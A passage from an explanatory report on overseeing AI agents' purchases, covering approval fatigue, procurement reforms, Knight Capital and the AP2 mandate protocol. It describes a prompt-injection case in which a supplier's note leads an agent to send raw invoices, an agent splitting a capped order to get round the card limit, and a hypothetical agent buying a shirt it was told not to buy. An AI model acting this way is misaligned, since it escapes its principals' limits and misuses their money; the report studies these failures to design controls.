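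One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an AI agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Their argument is more convincing when an agent runs a whole purchasing process and asks for approval at the end than when it makes a single purchase, where the user may only have to look at an item, a seller and a price.

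Mitchell and colleagues don't want to abandon oversight. They propose a long list of remedies, and several would suit a purchasing department:

- Approvers record their own view before they see the AI agent's recommendation. An office manager might write down a fair price for toner, for example.
- The organisation plants known errors among the requests and gives approvers who miss them a break or more training.
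- People take turns at approving, and nobody approves a purchase that benefits them.

Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure how well a company's own approvers check. But they give approvers more requests to review, and staff may resent being tested.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Other researchers think much of the problem lies in the requests, and Anthropic's data offers some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. But users who reject that many plans are clearly reading at least some of them.

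Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the wording and layout of approval requests with 80 volunteers. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

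Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. With only a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth format contained the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

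Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. The better requests also took longer to read (a median of 33 seconds for the fourth format and 16 for the first). They also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

The same approach would have helped with Operator's egg purchase. The approval request could have read, "You asked for the cheapest dozen eggs. This order costs $31.43, including $18.24 for delivery, a tip and other charges," rather than just, "Place this Instacart order?" The figures would have to come from the shop or the payment system, because Operator had the total wrong. Hossain and colleagues say their design likewise relies on a separate record of what the AI agent did, never on the agent's description.

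Software can reduce the number of approval requests by grouping them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an AI agent's changes for the user to review together, so that only sensitive actions need an immediate answer. On 112 routine tasks, it required less interaction from users without reducing the success rate. A shopping cart can also hold an agent's choices for review, since nothing in it is final until somebody pays. The timing of requests matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of everything at the end.

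Software could also learn from earlier answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. An AI agent that starts ordering coffee by itself after 20 approvals might be relying on 20 clicks the user made without thinking. Yan suggests that the software should use such a pattern only to propose a narrow rule, which the user then confirms. Yan also suggests letting actions that can be undone go ahead after a short countdown unless the user objects.

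### What a yes is worth

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 purchases, of which 20 (2%) are bad. The table applies the error rates from the experiments to these purchases.

| Approver | Bad purchases approved | Good purchases refused | Chance that an approved purchase is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action in Yan's simulated day | 8 of 20 | 58 of 980 | 0.9% |
| Sees a bare request (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 of 20 | 82 of 980 | 1.2% |
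| Sees the consequences put together (same study) | 5 of 20 | 139 of 980 | 0.6% |
| Typical tester in Anthropic's experiment | 17 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 1.8% |
| Tester who has already seen 50 or more requests | 19 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 2.0% |

The table assumes that Anthropic's testers refuse 3% of good requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests of all kinds. None of these experiments was mainly about purchases, and the first two studies included far more bad requests than most people would see in real life. With fewer bad requests, people would probably catch a smaller share of them and refuse fewer good ones.

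When an alert approver says yes to a clear request, the risk falls by more than half. An approver who has already answered 50 requests has formal authority over the purchase but little real authority, and the principal learns almost nothing from their yes.

In this example, clearer requests lead the approver to stop six more bad purchases than bare requests do, but also to refuse 57 more good ones. If a refusal only means asking the AI agent to try again, the extra refusals may be worth it to stop a $3,900 mistake. They probably aren't worth it for a $5 box of paper clips.

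The earlier spending-cap calculation assumed that the approver catches half of the worthless purchases. That looks reasonable for someone who sees a few well-explained requests, but much too optimistic for someone who sees dozens a day. The catch rate also depends on what the request shows. The clinic's office manager might well reject a year's supply of toner because the printers will soon be gone, but even a careful manager couldn't question new bank details that the request left out.

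## What replaced approvers when people removed them before?

Organisations let people spend money without prior approval long before AI agents existed. They could do so because approval is only one of several controls on spending, and the others can partly replace it. Three cases show mixed results. Purchase cards in the US government and an experiment with procurement officers in Pakistan both saved money. In automated share trading, a company lost over $460 million after a 45-minute software failure.

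### The usual controls

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who run them don't bear the financial consequences of their decisions. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argued that in large companies, charities and similar organisations, the people who ratify and monitor decisions are usually not the people who propose them and carry them out. A small firm has less need for this separation if its owner makes the decisions and bears the losses from mistakes.

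A shopper is in much the same position as that owner, which helps explain why households manage without a second signature on purchases. A household that uses an AI agent has more reason to want a separate check.

Companies commonly provide such checks in three ways. Separation of duties means different people order, approve, receive and pay for goods, so a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice. An approval threshold sends purchases above a certain amount to a manager and lets smaller ones through. In three-way matching, accounts staff compare the order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice, and pay only if all three agree.

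| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | a buyer who invents an order or takes the goods home | collusion, and mistakes that look reasonable to everyone |
| Approval threshold | single large purchases | a large purchase split into small ones |
| Three-way matching | wrong amounts, and bills for goods that never came | useless goods that arrive exactly as ordered |

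Only the threshold would give anyone at the clinic a chance to question the $3,900 toner order on the grounds that the clinic has new printers. Matching would confirm that the cartridges ordered had arrived at the agreed price. It might also miss the changed bank details, since the genuine supplier could deliver the toner and send a genuine invoice while the money went to a thief.

Matching also works best when a firm pays after delivery. A card payment at an online checkout comes before delivery, so a human or AI agent who buys this way can match the documents only after paying.

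### Purchase cards

US federal agencies began giving staff purchase cards in the late 1980s so they could buy small items directly from suppliers without going through a slow paper process. A 1994 law let certain employees make small purchases without getting competing quotes if they thought the price was reasonable. Spending on the cards grew from $527 million in 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

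Each card has a per-purchase limit, and the agency can block types of merchant, such as casinos, using the codes that card companies assign to businesses. Each month the cardholder checks the statement against receipts, and an approving official, often the cardholder's supervisor, signs off on purchases already made.

Some prior approval remained. Government guidance asks cardholders to keep a record of who requested a purchase or, if the purchase was their own idea, of its approval. But this approval can be very broad. *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an agency that authorised a cardholder to buy engineering supplies, road crew supplies and simple services for a whole year. The Department of the Interior gave its cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases, partly because staff working outdoors couldn't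 easily wait for permission.

The programme's early record was poor. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) checked a random sample of purchases over $50 for proof of two basic controls, that the purchase was properly authorised and that someone besides the cardholder had received the goods. An estimated 41% lacked proof of one or both (margin of error 31% to 51%). Agencies couldn't show proper authorisation for 15% of purchases, or independent receipt for 34%. Among purchases above $2,500, 48% lacked proof of one or both.

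The audit's examples show how badly review after the fact can go, though a missing signature doesn't make a purchase bad and the audit wasn't designed to estimate the amount of fraud. A postmaster charged two internet dating services to a government card for 15 months. These were the only charges on the monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid all of them. An employee at the Department of Agriculture paid $642,000 to a live-in boyfriend over six years, until a whistleblower reported it. At Homeland Security, a cardholder who needed competing quotes for some computers asked the colleague who wanted the computers to supply two "higher priced" quotes.

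GAO found much better results in 2017, when it looked at purchases of up to $3,000 from fiscal year 2014. Approval records were incomplete for 22% of purchases, and 28% lacked proof that someone other than the buyer had received the goods. But GAO estimated that only 2% were improper, meaning that the agency shouldn't have made them or paid the wrong amount. Its sample of 300 contained five improper purchases. One was a $2 charge that an official approved by mistake, and two counted as improper because the agencies had no paperwork at all. A separate search through high-risk types of purchase found no improper ones.

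Between the two audits, the government introduced more training, better tools for monitoring transactions and a law requiring stronger controls. These changes probably helped, but the audits sampled different purchases and tested different documents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is real. More recent reports from single agencies are also reassuring. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Social Security Administration Charge Card Program Risk* (2026) rated the risk low, on about $21 million of purchase card spending. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no violations in the six months to March 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

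The cards seem to save far more than they lose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, estimates that they save about $1.7 billion a year in administrative costs. That is $87 for each of the 19.5 million card transactions made in 2014. The average small purchase was $468. If 2% of these purchases were improper and the government lost their whole value, the loss would average about $9 a purchase. If the true rate were 8%, roughly the top of GAO's margin of error, the loss would be $37.

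This comparison is rough. The $87 is the programme's own estimate of its savings compared with the whole paper process, which involved much more than approval. "Improper" also leaves out purchases that broke no rule but wasted money, such as toner for printers about to be discarded. Still, the gap is wide enough that cards would probably save money overall even under assumptions less favourable to them.

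### Which controls on the cards worked?

Automatic limits worked best where somebody could predict the purchase, and commuting costs are more predictable than most office budgets. Some federal staff receive a commuting card that works only at a few types of merchant, mostly transport companies, and has a monthly limit equal to the employee's travel benefit. All 11 of these card transactions in GAO's 2017 sample failed the paperwork test because nobody formally approved the statements, but the card's limits left little room for misuse.

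Limits can also contain a loss that nobody has noticed. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that an airman used a government card to withdraw more than $10,500 at two Maryland casinos in 2023. The airman made nine more attempts, totalling $3,500, but the card had reached its limit. A programme manager contacted the airman's commander a year after the withdrawals began. Blocking the card at casinos would have prevented all the withdrawals.

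Blocks on purchase cards weaken when people make exceptions to them. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) examined 24 purchases by National Archives staff from types of merchant that their cards normally blocked. For 19 of these, the staff who lifted the block hadn't obtained enough information to judge whether the purchase was necessary. The block then stayed off until somebody remembered to restore it.

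The same audit found an employee who had saved a colleague's card details in a personal online shopping account. Operator bought the $31 eggs with a card saved in a similar way. Another cardholder, whose limit was $5,000 per purchase, paid the same merchant twice, one minute apart, for a total of $5,794.71. The auditors picked high-risk purchases to review, so these problems may be uncommon.

Review after the fact depends on the reviewer having time to do it. *Purchase Cards*, a 2006 GAO testimony on Homeland Security, cites GAO's guideline of at most seven cardholders for each approving official. One person administered and oversaw the Coast Guard's entire card programme, which spent over $227 million a year.

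But a reviewer can also find savings that an approver would miss. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, describes a regional office of the Department of Veterans Affairs that studied its card payments for wheelchair ramps, realised that a single agreement with a supplier would be cheaper, and saved $1.1 million. Someone approving one ramp at a time could easily have thought every price reasonable.

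In 2025 the government abruptly restored prior approval. An executive order of 26 February froze most cards for 30 days, and staff who needed an exception had to go through the head of their agency and the Department of Government Efficiency (GSA, *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze*, 2025). GSA also set a $1 limit on its own cards (Fortune, 2025). *DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025) reported that the freeze disrupted purchases ranging from dumpster pickups at national parks to liquid nitrogen for military research. Its evidence came from affected employees and internal records, and a sudden freeze does more damage than a well-run approval process. But the disruption shows how much routine work had come to depend on buying without prior approval.

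### Procurement officers in Punjab

The cards arrived with many other reforms, so it is hard to isolate the effect of removing approval. Bandiera, Best and colleagues isolated it much better in an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). They worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers, who buy everyday supplies for public offices. Normally, government accountants had to approve an officer's paperwork before the supplier got paid.

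The researchers gave some officers more autonomy. These officers received cash they could spend without the accountants' prior approval, and for other purchases the accountants could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for good performance, and a third had both autonomy and bonuses.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the accountants often held up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little overall and worked only where the accountants didn't cause delays. This makes sense if suppliers charge more when they expect to be paid late, because an officer who is offered a bonus still can't make the accountants pay sooner.

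Bandiera and colleagues also found that officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement. That fits Aghion and Tirole's argument about initiative, but the argument mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. A principal who uses an AI agent should therefore expect to gain mainly from shorter delays. A household that approves a purchase in ten seconds has little delay to remove, while a company where requests wait three weeks for a signature could gain a lot.

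VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary for policymakers, concludes that checking purchases before payment probably does more harm than good in many places. It recommends more autonomy, with rigorous audits afterwards.

Evidence from Hungary is less favourable to autonomy. Ferenc Szucs, in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), studied a reform that let public bodies skip open auctions for contracts whose expected value was below a threshold. Many bodies then set expected values just under it. After correcting for this, Szucs found that discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors and benefited firms with political connections.

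The two studies examined the removal of different controls. Officers in Punjab no longer had to go through a slow approver, but they were buying standard goods, whose prices are easy to compare. In Hungary, public bodies could avoid competition between suppliers, often for work that is harder to price. So a principal who stops approving purchases should be more reluctant to give up competing offers. AI agents can collect these offers with little effort, but that helps only if they choose among them in the principal's interest.

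### Knight Capital

The card users and procurement officers could usually recognise an absurd purchase before making it, but the software at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, could not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, reconstructed what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

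Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether the old function still worked without it.

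In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on the old function on that server. The function kept sending orders to the exchanges because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

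The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), nearly bankrupted the firm.

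Knight had people and limits, but they weren't connected to the router. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the positions built up at an even pace, Knight passed that limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limit.

Before the market opened, Knight's internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem without disconnecting the router. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there as well.

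### Limits that act before the order

The SEC had already adopted a rule, known as the market access rule, to prevent this sort of failure. Since July 2011 it had required firms with direct access to the exchanges to have automatic controls that block

- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset total for credit or capital
- orders that look like mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones.

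Firms also have to review these controls regularly, and the chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply. Nobody has to approve individual trades, which would be impossible at this speed.

Knight hadn't complied with the rule and paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under it, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The firm had a control on prices, but it didn't cover these orders. Even if it had, it probably wouldn't have stopped them, because most of the harm came from the number of trades. A price check would have been more useful in the Quoine case in Singapore, where trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate.

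The SEC pointed out several simple controls that Knight lacked. A check by a second technician, which applies separation of duties to software, could have caught the missing code. The router could have compared the orders going out with those that came in, much as accounts staff match an invoice to an order. Either control might have saved the firm hundreds of millions of dollars.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. A company whose AI agent buys the wrong toner could easily make the same error by only adding a rule about toner.

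### When could an AI agent do without an approver?

The successful cases had some features that Knight lacked. AI agents have some of them, or could have.

| Condition | Purchase cards and Punjab | Knight Capital | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer can recognise a senseless purchase | usually | no | often, if they have the relevant facts |
| A limit stops spending automatically | yes, on the cards | no | yes, if the principal sets one |
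| The buyer can suffer for misusing the money | yes | no, though the firm did | no |
| People have time to notice a problem | yes | no | depends on how fast they buy |

An AI agent's judgement falls somewhere between a cardholder's and the router's. A current model asked to buy one cartridge would probably detect the error before it placed its thousandth order. But it might not if a fault hid the earlier orders from it, which is roughly what happened to Knight's router. A separate program that compares completed purchases with the principal's request would catch the extra orders without needing any judgement.

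AI agents are also less likely to steal. Much of the misconduct in GAO's 2008 audit involved cardholders who bought things for themselves, such as a video iPod or a dating service, which an AI agent has no reason to do. A person normally receives what the agent orders, so there is already some separation of duties. A thief could still trick the agent into paying a false supplier or sending goods to the wrong address, and an employee could misuse it, so somebody should still confirm what arrived.

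The risk of many identical mistakes is higher with AI agents than with people. Suppose a company has 100 offices, and each buyer has a 2% chance of misreading a new supplier's price list. If the buyers work independently, about two offices will get it wrong, and more than ten is extremely unlikely. If all 100 offices use the same AI agent and it reads the list the same way every time, there is a 98% chance that no office gets it wrong and a 2% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the worst case is 50 times the average. Limits on each purchase or each office would do little to reduce this risk, so the company would also need a limit on the total across all offices, like the one the market access rule requires.

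The cards and the Punjab experiment reduced the power of approvers but still left the purchase to a person who worked in or for the office that needed it. A federal cardholder who buys toner may walk past the printers every day and hear that they are being replaced. When an AI agent buys something unattended, the company loses what the buyer knew as well as what the approver knew.

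## Can spending limits and signed mandates replace approval at checkout?

Spending limits and mandates can restrict what an AI agent buys without that knowledge, but they can't restore it. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a principal allows an AI agent to buy and on what terms, so the shop and the payment company can check an order themselves. Either a limit or a mandate could have stopped the clinic's $3,900 toner order, but wouldn't necessarily stop a $400 order of toner for printers the clinic no longer has.

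### Limits on a card

The simplest tool is a single-use card number, which works for only one payment. A cap per order limits each payment, and a cap per period limits total spending over a month or a quarter. A list of allowed sellers restricts where the money can go. An expiry date ends the permission even if the principal forgets about it.

A cap per order, like a manager's approval threshold, applies to each payment separately, so a buyer can get past it by splitting a large purchase into small ones. Suppose the clinic caps each order at $500 and its card declines the $3,900 order. If the supplier will still give the bulk price, the agent could place seven orders of $500 and one of $400. An agent told to get the lowest price per cartridge might do this without being dishonest, because it treats the declined payment as an obstacle to work around.

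The table shows how four sets of limits would handle the eight orders if the agent placed them all in one morning and the supplier charged the card when it shipped the goods the next day.

| Limits | Orders that go through | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per order | 8 | $3,900 |
| $500 per order and $1,000 a month, counting completed charges | 8 | $3,900 |
| $500 per order and $1,000 a month, counting orders on approval | 2 | $1,000 |
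| One single-use card with a $500 limit | 1 | $500 |

A monthly budget that counts only completed charges fails here because no charge has reached the card when the agent places the eighth order. Budgets for AI agents should therefore also count orders that have not yet been charged.

Card limits also work with little information. A card company can see the seller and the total, but merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Signed mandates add that information.

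### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on digital signatures, which the signer makes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key made the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

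The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the AI agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits before there is a cart to approve, and a closed mandate authorises a specific cart at a specific price.

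| Party | What it signs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted surface, such as the approval screen in a wallet app | the mandates that the user approves | the user's identity, for example by fingerprint |
| AI agent | the closed mandates, if the purchase is unattended | nothing that the other parties rely on |
| Merchant | the cart and a receipt for the order | that the cart fits the Checkout Mandate |
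| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | nothing, but it releases the means of payment | that the payment fits the Payment Mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | a receipt for the payment | that the payment belongs to this cart |

One company can play several of these roles. The trusted surface can't use a language model, and every check has to run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. The designers require this because they assume nobody can yet prevent prompt injection. AP2's security rules treat every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

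In an attended purchase, the AI agent fills a cart, the merchant signs it, and the trusted surface shows the user the items and the total. If the user agrees, the trusted surface signs closed mandates for that cart. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase. The merchant then checks the Checkout Mandate and charges the token. The user still approves the purchase, as in an ordinary checkout, but the signed mandates provide a better record of it. According to the specification, a normal checkout page can often serve the same purpose.

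An unattended purchase takes more steps:

1. The AI agent turns the user's request into a set of limits and repeats back what it thinks it should buy.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check. It signs open mandates, which name the AI agent's own key so that no other agent can use them. The user can now leave.
3. The AI agent finds a product and fills a cart, which the merchant signs.
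4. The AI agent signs closed mandates for that cart with its own key and attaches the open ones.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a token.
6. The merchant compares the cart with the user's limits and charges the token, and the payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that cart.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

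If the merchant can't tell whether an order meets a limit, it can refuse and escalate by asking the user to approve the finished cart. AP2 also lets a merchant ask for confirmation when the request is too vague to match to a specific product.

To protect privacy, each company sees only the limits it has to check. A credential provider might see a $400 payment to a toner supplier but not the cartridges being bought. Each company therefore also has less information that could make it suspect a purchase.

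In the September 2025 version, an Intent Mandate recorded the user's request, a Cart Mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a Payment Mandate alerted the card network that an AI agent was involved. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, uses the same two mandates for every purchase. Purchases now differ in whether the user approves the closed form of the mandates or only the open one. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presented unattended payments as new in this version, although the first version had already described them.

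### The toner order as a mandate

Suppose the clinic uses four cartridges a month at $100 each and gives its AI agent a standing order for the rest of the quarter. The middle column of the table shows the limits the clinic might set using AP2's fields.

| Field | The clinic's limit | The $3,900 order |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable items | the cartridge that its printers take | passes |
| Quantity | 4 | fails, because a year's supply is 48 |
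| Merchant and payee | the usual supplier | passes if the seller is genuine |
| Amount per order | up to $500 | fails |
| Frequency | monthly, at most three times | passes |
| Total budget | $1,000 | fails |
| Expiry | end of the quarter | passes |

The order fails three checks, and any one failure would be enough to stop it. The agent couldn't split it into smaller orders, because it can order only once a month. If the clinic allowed orders "on demand" and left out the total budget, the agent could buy four cartridges as often as it liked. AP2 counts each payment against the budget when the payment is approved, so the agent can't exceed the budget by ordering faster than the supplier charges.

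The fixed payee offers less protection against the changed bank account than it seems to. It should stop a payment to a thief who uses a different name or merchant account. But AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and a website, and has no field for a bank account. If the clinic pays by card, the supplier's payment processor holds the account details, and a fraudulent email to the clinic can't change them. Bank transfers, which Google plans to support more fully, are riskier. The payment company would have to match the supplier's identifier to an account it had verified itself. If it took the account number from the clinic's supplier file, the thief would get the money.

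The budget limit also has a gap, because it covers only what the AI agent spends under this mandate. If the clinic separately spends $700 of its remaining $1,000 on gloves, the agent can still spend $1,000 on toner. To protect the whole budget, the clinic would need one limit across all its purchases, or someone to replace the mandate whenever the budget changed.

No field records that the clinic is replacing its printers. This month's order is fine. Next month the agent buys four more cartridges for printers the clinic no longer has, and the order passes every check. A third order fails because it would take the total to $1,200. The clinic wastes $400 instead of about $3,500, which is a large improvement for a few minutes' work.

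The office manager could save that $400 too by setting the mandate to expire before the new printers arrive. The expiry date would reflect what the manager knew, but the mandate wouldn't include the reason for it. This works only if the person who knows about the lease helps write the mandate.

AP2 also lets companies define new kinds of limit, so in theory the clinic could add one that checks which printers it has. But the supplier would have to apply it without seeing the lease, and a merchant that doesn't recognise a limit has to refuse the order. The clinic's own software could more easily compare the order with a list of its printers before the AI agent signs anything.

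Limits also block good purchases. If the clinic were keeping its printers, a year's supply would save $900, but this mandate would still block it. The quantity has to match exactly, so the agent couldn't buy a fifth cartridge in a busy month. An approver could make an exception in either case.

The units for spending limits also leave room for error. AP2's documentation defines the cap per order in cents, so $500 becomes 50000, but one of its examples gives a cap of 100.50. Its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A clinic that entered 50000 as its budget, meaning $500, could authorise $50,000. For repeat orders, one rule lets an agent use a mandate every month, but another forbids it to present a mandate again unless the last attempt was rejected. It isn't clear how a standing order can satisfy both.

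### What a signature proves

The office manager's signature on the toner mandate is good evidence that the manager allowed the AI agent to buy within the mandate's limits. The agent's signature on the order shows that the authorized agent placed it. Neither signature shows that the manager read the limits carefully or that the clinic needed the toner.

A signed mandate is weaker evidence that the user agreed if the user doesn't hold the signing key. AP2 allows the company behind the AI agent to sign on the user's behalf after the user consents on the company's own approval screen. Merchants then have to rely on the company's claim that the user consented.

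A signature also can't show that the limits match what the user wanted. The AI agent writes the limits, and the specification leaves open how the agent should interpret the request. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to turn into limits, but "close to the main stage" is not. The nearest field is a list of acceptable items, so somebody would have to list suitable seats before the tickets went on sale. Without that list, two seats at the back for $990 would satisfy the mandate.

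The first version of AP2 partly addressed this problem with "Prompt Playback", which Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* describes as a plain-language account of how the AI agent understood the request. The user signed this account along with the limits, so if the user complained about the seats, an investigator could see where the misunderstanding arose. In version 0.2, the agent still has to repeat the task to the user, but none of the standard fields store that account.

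Signing a mandate is a kind of approval, with some of the same weaknesses. People may accept whatever limits the AI agent suggests. Or they may ask it to check with them about everything, as most participants did when they wrote their own rules in the permission experiment. But they would have far fewer mandates to sign than purchases to approve, so they should have less approval fatigue. They may also read mandates more carefully, as programmers seem to do with their AI agents' plans.

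### Objections and replies

A mandate can't restrict an AI agent that has another way to pay. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway through the user's account. The retailer has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

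Operator's egg purchase went wrong in much the same way, and AP2 would have prevented it only if Instacart had asked for a mandate. AP2's designers suggest that shops that don't use mandates can fall back on an ordinary checkout with a person present. An agent with a saved password and card could check out without that person. A principal who relies on mandates should therefore remove stored cards from any account the agent can use.

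Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each instruction into a signed rule, with a reference number that the shop and the payment service also record. The shop would check the rule before accepting the order. AP2 already does some of this, but it doesn't specify how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them.

Massar has a similar concern about what happens after a purchase. Someone who buys shoes with a phone may want to return them from a laptop that doesn't have the phone's signing key. A customer who switches to another AI agent may not be able to bring the old mandates. If the company behind the agent closes, part of the evidence for a dispute could disappear. Massar considers AP2 sound for a single transaction but not for everything that follows it. Massar runs a company that is building longer-lasting records for purchases by AI agents, so would benefit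 if others agreed.

These objections concern the first version, and the current version addresses some of them. Merchants can supply the checkout records and payment companies can supply the payment records, so the evidence need not disappear with the AI agent. The specification still does not cover how long to store these records. The shoe buyer could also return the shoes in the ordinary way, with an order number.

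The designers argue that a manipulated AI agent can do only limited damage. If hidden text on a website leads the agent to choose badly, the merchant and the credential provider still enforce the user's limits, so the worst outcome is "strictly bounded". This is a good argument for narrow mandates. Someone who took control of the clinic's toner agent could make it buy unwanted cartridges from the usual supplier, but would gain little. A mandate to spend up to $1,000 at any shop would be much more useful to a thief.

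AP2's protection against duplicate orders is weaker. A manipulated agent might sign several carts under a mandate meant for one, and AP2 relies on ordinary code in the agent's software to prevent this. Credential providers and card networks may reject the extra orders, but the specification doesn't require them to.

### Rival standards and adoption

Mastercard developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, with Google. In April 2026 both companies gave their standards to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that developed passkeys to replace passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will use the two as a starting point for its own specifications. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation also helps keep Google at the centre of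 this market.

Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user gives permission and passes it on, while Verifiable Intent provides proof of that permission for banks, card networks and merchants to check. Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, usually on their own device, and shows each company only the details it needs. The two overlap somewhat, since AP2's mandates already have signatures and hide unnecessary details. But Verifiable Intent also works without AP2, which could make it useful to companies that choose another system.

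Other systems include Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's tools for AI agents. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents for comment. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that several standards will coexist, each handling a different part of a purchase. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working in September to make their systems compatible.

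The card networks have commercial reasons to take part. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that Visa and Mastercard are competing both to process AI agents' payments and to set the rules on what agents may pay for. Mastercard also has a new partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

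Adoption is at an early stage. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by AI agents had reached "real deployments, real pilot volume", but that companies hesitated when the stakes were high. Agent Pay already supports purchases in travel and retail. Figures for AP2 are harder to find. Its sample programs use simulated payment companies, and according to its documentation, the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases. For now, a clinic that wants its AI agent to buy toner unattended would probably find it easier to use a virtual card with a low limit.

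## Who should review the purchases that rules do not settle?

Spending limits and mandates settle most routine purchases, but some remain doubtful, such as an order from a new seller or an unusually large order of a familiar item. A second AI system or a person can review these before payment, or someone can check them afterwards. The choice depends mostly on whether the reviewer knows anything the AI agent didn't, and on how fully the principal can undo a mistake.

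### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

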